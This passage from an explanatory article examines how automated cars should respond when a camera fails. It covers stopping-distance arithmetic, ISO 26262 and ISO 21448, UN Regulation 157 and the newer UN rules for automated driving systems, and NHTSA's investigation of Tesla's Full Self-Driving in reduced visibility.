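| 130 km/h | 11 m | 163 m | 174 m |

Any delay between detecting the failure and applying the brakes comes on top. Another 0.3 seconds would add 7.5 metres at 90 km/h.

The remaining sensors have to cover this distance. The nuScenes lidar reaches 70 metres, which is too short for a gentle stop from 90 km/h. If the lidar first detects a stationary van at 70 metres and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, the car has to brake at 5 m/s². To brake at no more than 4 m/s², it must already have slowed to about 81 km/h when the lidar detects the van. Radar reaches up to 250 metres, but its sparse returns make it harder to tell a stopped vehicle from a sign or a bridge. The side cameras don't cover the central 40 degrees.

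A car that loses its only view ahead must rely on its last good image. If that image showed 100 metres of clear road, the car could brake at 4 m/s² from 90 km/h and stop with about 14 metres to spare, or 0.6 seconds of travel at that speed. If the image showed only 60 metres, the car would have to brake at 6 m/s² to stop within the road it had observed.

Harder braking moves some of the danger to the traffic behind. Suppose another driver follows one second behind at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If our car brakes at 4 m/s², that driver can stop in time by braking at 4.8 m/s². If our car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind would have to brake at 11.8 m/s², which is beyond the physical limit.

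The stopped car is then an obstacle. A driver who approaches it at 130 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 163 metres to stop. On a bend, over the brow of a hill or in fog, that driver may not see the car soon enough. Stopping in the lane is reasonable on a quiet street at 30 km/h, but on a motorway the car should leave the lane if its sensors still allow it.

### Fault or insufficient performance

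The international standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. Another international standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is not good enough for the situation.

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a short circuit that blanks the front camera. It requires engineers to identify such faults and design the car to detect them and reach a safe state before they can cause harm. The standard calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval. In the delivery-van example, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the van is 40 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 24 metres and the 0.3-second reaction takes another 4, which leaves about 12 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to detect the dead camera.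 Emergency braking at 10 m/s² extends that to about 1.9 seconds.

ISO 21448 covers a camera blinded by low sun, because the camera, cable and computer all meet their specifications but the system cannot perceive the road well enough.

A dead camera followed by a confident plan falls under both. The camera has malfunctioned, but the planner is working as trained, and it produces a smooth path because its training didn't cover what to do without images. This combination is easy to miss if one team tests whether the car detects broken hardware and another tests the planner with working cameras. Engineers have to inject the hardware fault and then measure how the planner drives until the safeguard takes effect.

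### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may look away but must be able to take over. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The details below come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026.

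The system must continuously check for failures and confirm the range at which it can detect objects. One example in the text is checking that, after starting, the system has detected at least one object at its declared range. This check goes further than a link check, which a camera behind dirty glass can pass.

If the system detects a failure that stops it from meeting the requirements, this happens:

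1. The system immediately asks the driver to take over. This is a "transition demand".
2. It continues to drive. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
3. After at most 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
4. If the driver has not responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request.
5. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, aiming for no more than 4 m/s².

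At 90 km/h, the car travels 250 metres in those 10 seconds. Including the three missed frames and the braking distance, it travels 336 metres. The sequence is safe only if the remaining sensors can support normal driving for that long. The regulation does not require lidar or radar, but a car that loses its whole forward view when one camera fails could not meet this condition at motorway speed.

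The regulation allows an immediate manoeuvre after a "severe" failure. A single sensor failure counts as severe only when something else also affects safe operation. Manufacturers must declare which failures trigger the immediate manoeuvre, and this declaration is very important for a car whose sensors overlap little.

Because stopping in the lane is dangerous, the regulation also allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The system must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, but it may not change lanes if a failure prevents it from doing so safely. Losing a rear camera can therefore require the car to stop while also preventing it from changing lanes to leave the motorway.

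The rules for these lane changes treat unseen road much as a cautious planner should. If the system detects nothing behind it in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond its actual rear detection range. The assumed speed is 30 km/h above the limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. From the regulation's values for a move towards a slower lane, the rear view the car needs is

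$$d_{\text{rear}}=0.4\,\Delta v+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\times3.7}+0.5\,v$$

Here *v* is the car's own speed and Δ*v* is how much faster the assumed vehicle is travelling, both in m/s. The first term is the distance the assumed vehicle gains before it brakes, the second is the distance it gains while braking at 3.7 m/s², and the third is the gap that must remain.

| Car's speed, on a road with a 120 km/h limit | Moving into | Rear view needed |
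|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | A slower lane | 46 m |
| 60 km/h | A slower lane | 103 m |
| 60 km/h | The hard shoulder | 15 m |

A car moving onto the hard shoulder doesn't need to see as far behind it, because the regulation assumes slower traffic there. On ordinary lanes, slowing down first more than doubles the distance the car must see behind it. A car that brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² slows to 57 km/h after three seconds, and may then be too slow to change lanes within the range of its rear sensors. If the sensors still cover the road ahead, changing lanes first and braking afterwards is often better.

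After the stop, the system switches off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. This prevents a car with an intermittent camera fault from repeatedly stopping and setting off again.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems, including vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring after deployment and recorders in the vehicles. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

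The rules exist in two forms with different legal status. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty parties of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so within about a month.

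The other form is a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26. It does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot.

The new rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition." AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish systems that rely on a fallback user from those that do not. If the fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must reach the stopped state on its own.

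Where the vehicle should stop was still under discussion in the months before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposed in April that systems with and without a fallback user should both aim for a safe location.

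According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE also observed that the draft reporting rules would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach the stopped state, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. If that gap remains, a car that stops in the fast lane after a camera failure could be missing from the statistics unless someone hits it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US auto industry, raised a different objection. It supported the global regulation but opposed a clause that said the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", arguing that an absolute rule doesn't account for obscured sensors or the physics of stopping. The stopping budget partly supports this, since a sudden failure can leave too little road for any response. But the manufacturer chooses the speed, sensor overlap and detection time, so it has considerable control over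 how often that happens.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user does not take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

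### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

The most detailed official record of camera degradation on the road concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA, the US regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one that killed a person and one that injured someone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

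That is the no-detections failure combined with a monitor that reacted too late. At 90 km/h, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 25 metres to stop, but stopping takes 31 metres even with instant braking at 10 m/s².

Tesla introduced a system for detecting degraded camera views when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. Even if it does, the technique would not help against fog, dust or a failed camera.

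NHTSA upgraded the preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and the number of vehicles covered grew from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. In its opening document, NHTSA extended the concern to the updated detection system and added six recent incidents for review. According to TTNews, the analysis could provide the basis for a recall, and Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

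In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the electric-car site Electrek, describes two that relate to sensor loss. One is for material connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The other concerns a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Making the alert less noticeable is a serious matter when the driver is the only fallback, because drivers respond more slowly when automation fails without warning.

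The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because the documents don't give the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. They also don't compare FSD with human drivers or with cars that have radar. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The documents provide much stronger evidence about late detection than about how dangerous FSD is overall.

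### A blank rear view and dangerous stops

The short circuit behind Tesla's 2025 rear-view recall occurs at power-up, when the car is normally standing still, so the safest response is to refuse to start automated driving. Regulation 157 allows the systems it covers to activate only after a successful self-check. If the image is blank, a driver can still use the mirrors or wait, but an automated planner needs software to make that decision.

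A driverless vehicle's response to an abnormal event can itself be dangerous. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. It did this because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, not because a sensor had failed. Stopping outside the lane is usually the better minimal risk condition, but here staying still would have been much safer. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. The draft global regulation requires vehicles to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs them to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that an agent may not be nearby.

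One problem can also stop many cars in a fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars can treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the number of requests caused delays. The cars' sensors were working, but a software update that disabled one camera across a fleet could create a similar backlog if the cars' fallback depended on remote help.

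### The dispute over redundancy

Tesla chief executive Elon Musk has argued for using cameras alone because, when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to decide which to believe, and this ambiguity adds risk. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written news digest, summarises this argument and adds that Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some cars before abandoning it. According to 快科技, Musk acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would outperform cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

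Waymo said in August 2024 that its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all around the vehicle. Its published safety material also describes a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

Tesla's and Waymo's cars would keep different capabilities after losing a front camera. Tesla's cars have at least two forward-facing cameras behind the windscreen, so losing one does not necessarily remove the forward view, as it does on the nuScenes cars. The remaining camera has a different field of view, and it gives much less protection against glare or mud than against a single dead camera, because it is behind the same glass and faces the same sun. A Waymo car would keep other cameras and could still measure the distance to a stopped van with lidar and radar, but it could not read a traffic light if it lost every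 forward-facing camera.

Musk's argument has some merit in normal driving, where a false radar target can cause needless braking. It is much weaker once the software has detected a camera failure. The software can ignore a camera it knows has failed, so there is no conflict to resolve, and the remaining sensors are the only evidence of what lies ahead. Before the software detects the failure, disagreement between sensors is useful, because a radar that still tracks a vehicle the cameras have lost gives the car a reason to slow down. Glare and dust also affect radar far less than cameras, so radar might have prevented crashes like those in NHTSA's investigation, although NHTSA has not concluded that it would have.

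More sensors do not guarantee a fallback either. A fusion detector's accuracy can collapse when it loses its lidar, even with six working cameras, if it has had only ordinary training. A multi-sensor car may therefore depend on one sensor as heavily as a Tesla depends on its cameras. After a failure, the extra sensors help only if the model has learned to drive without any one of them, or if a separate program can stop the car using the sensors that still work.
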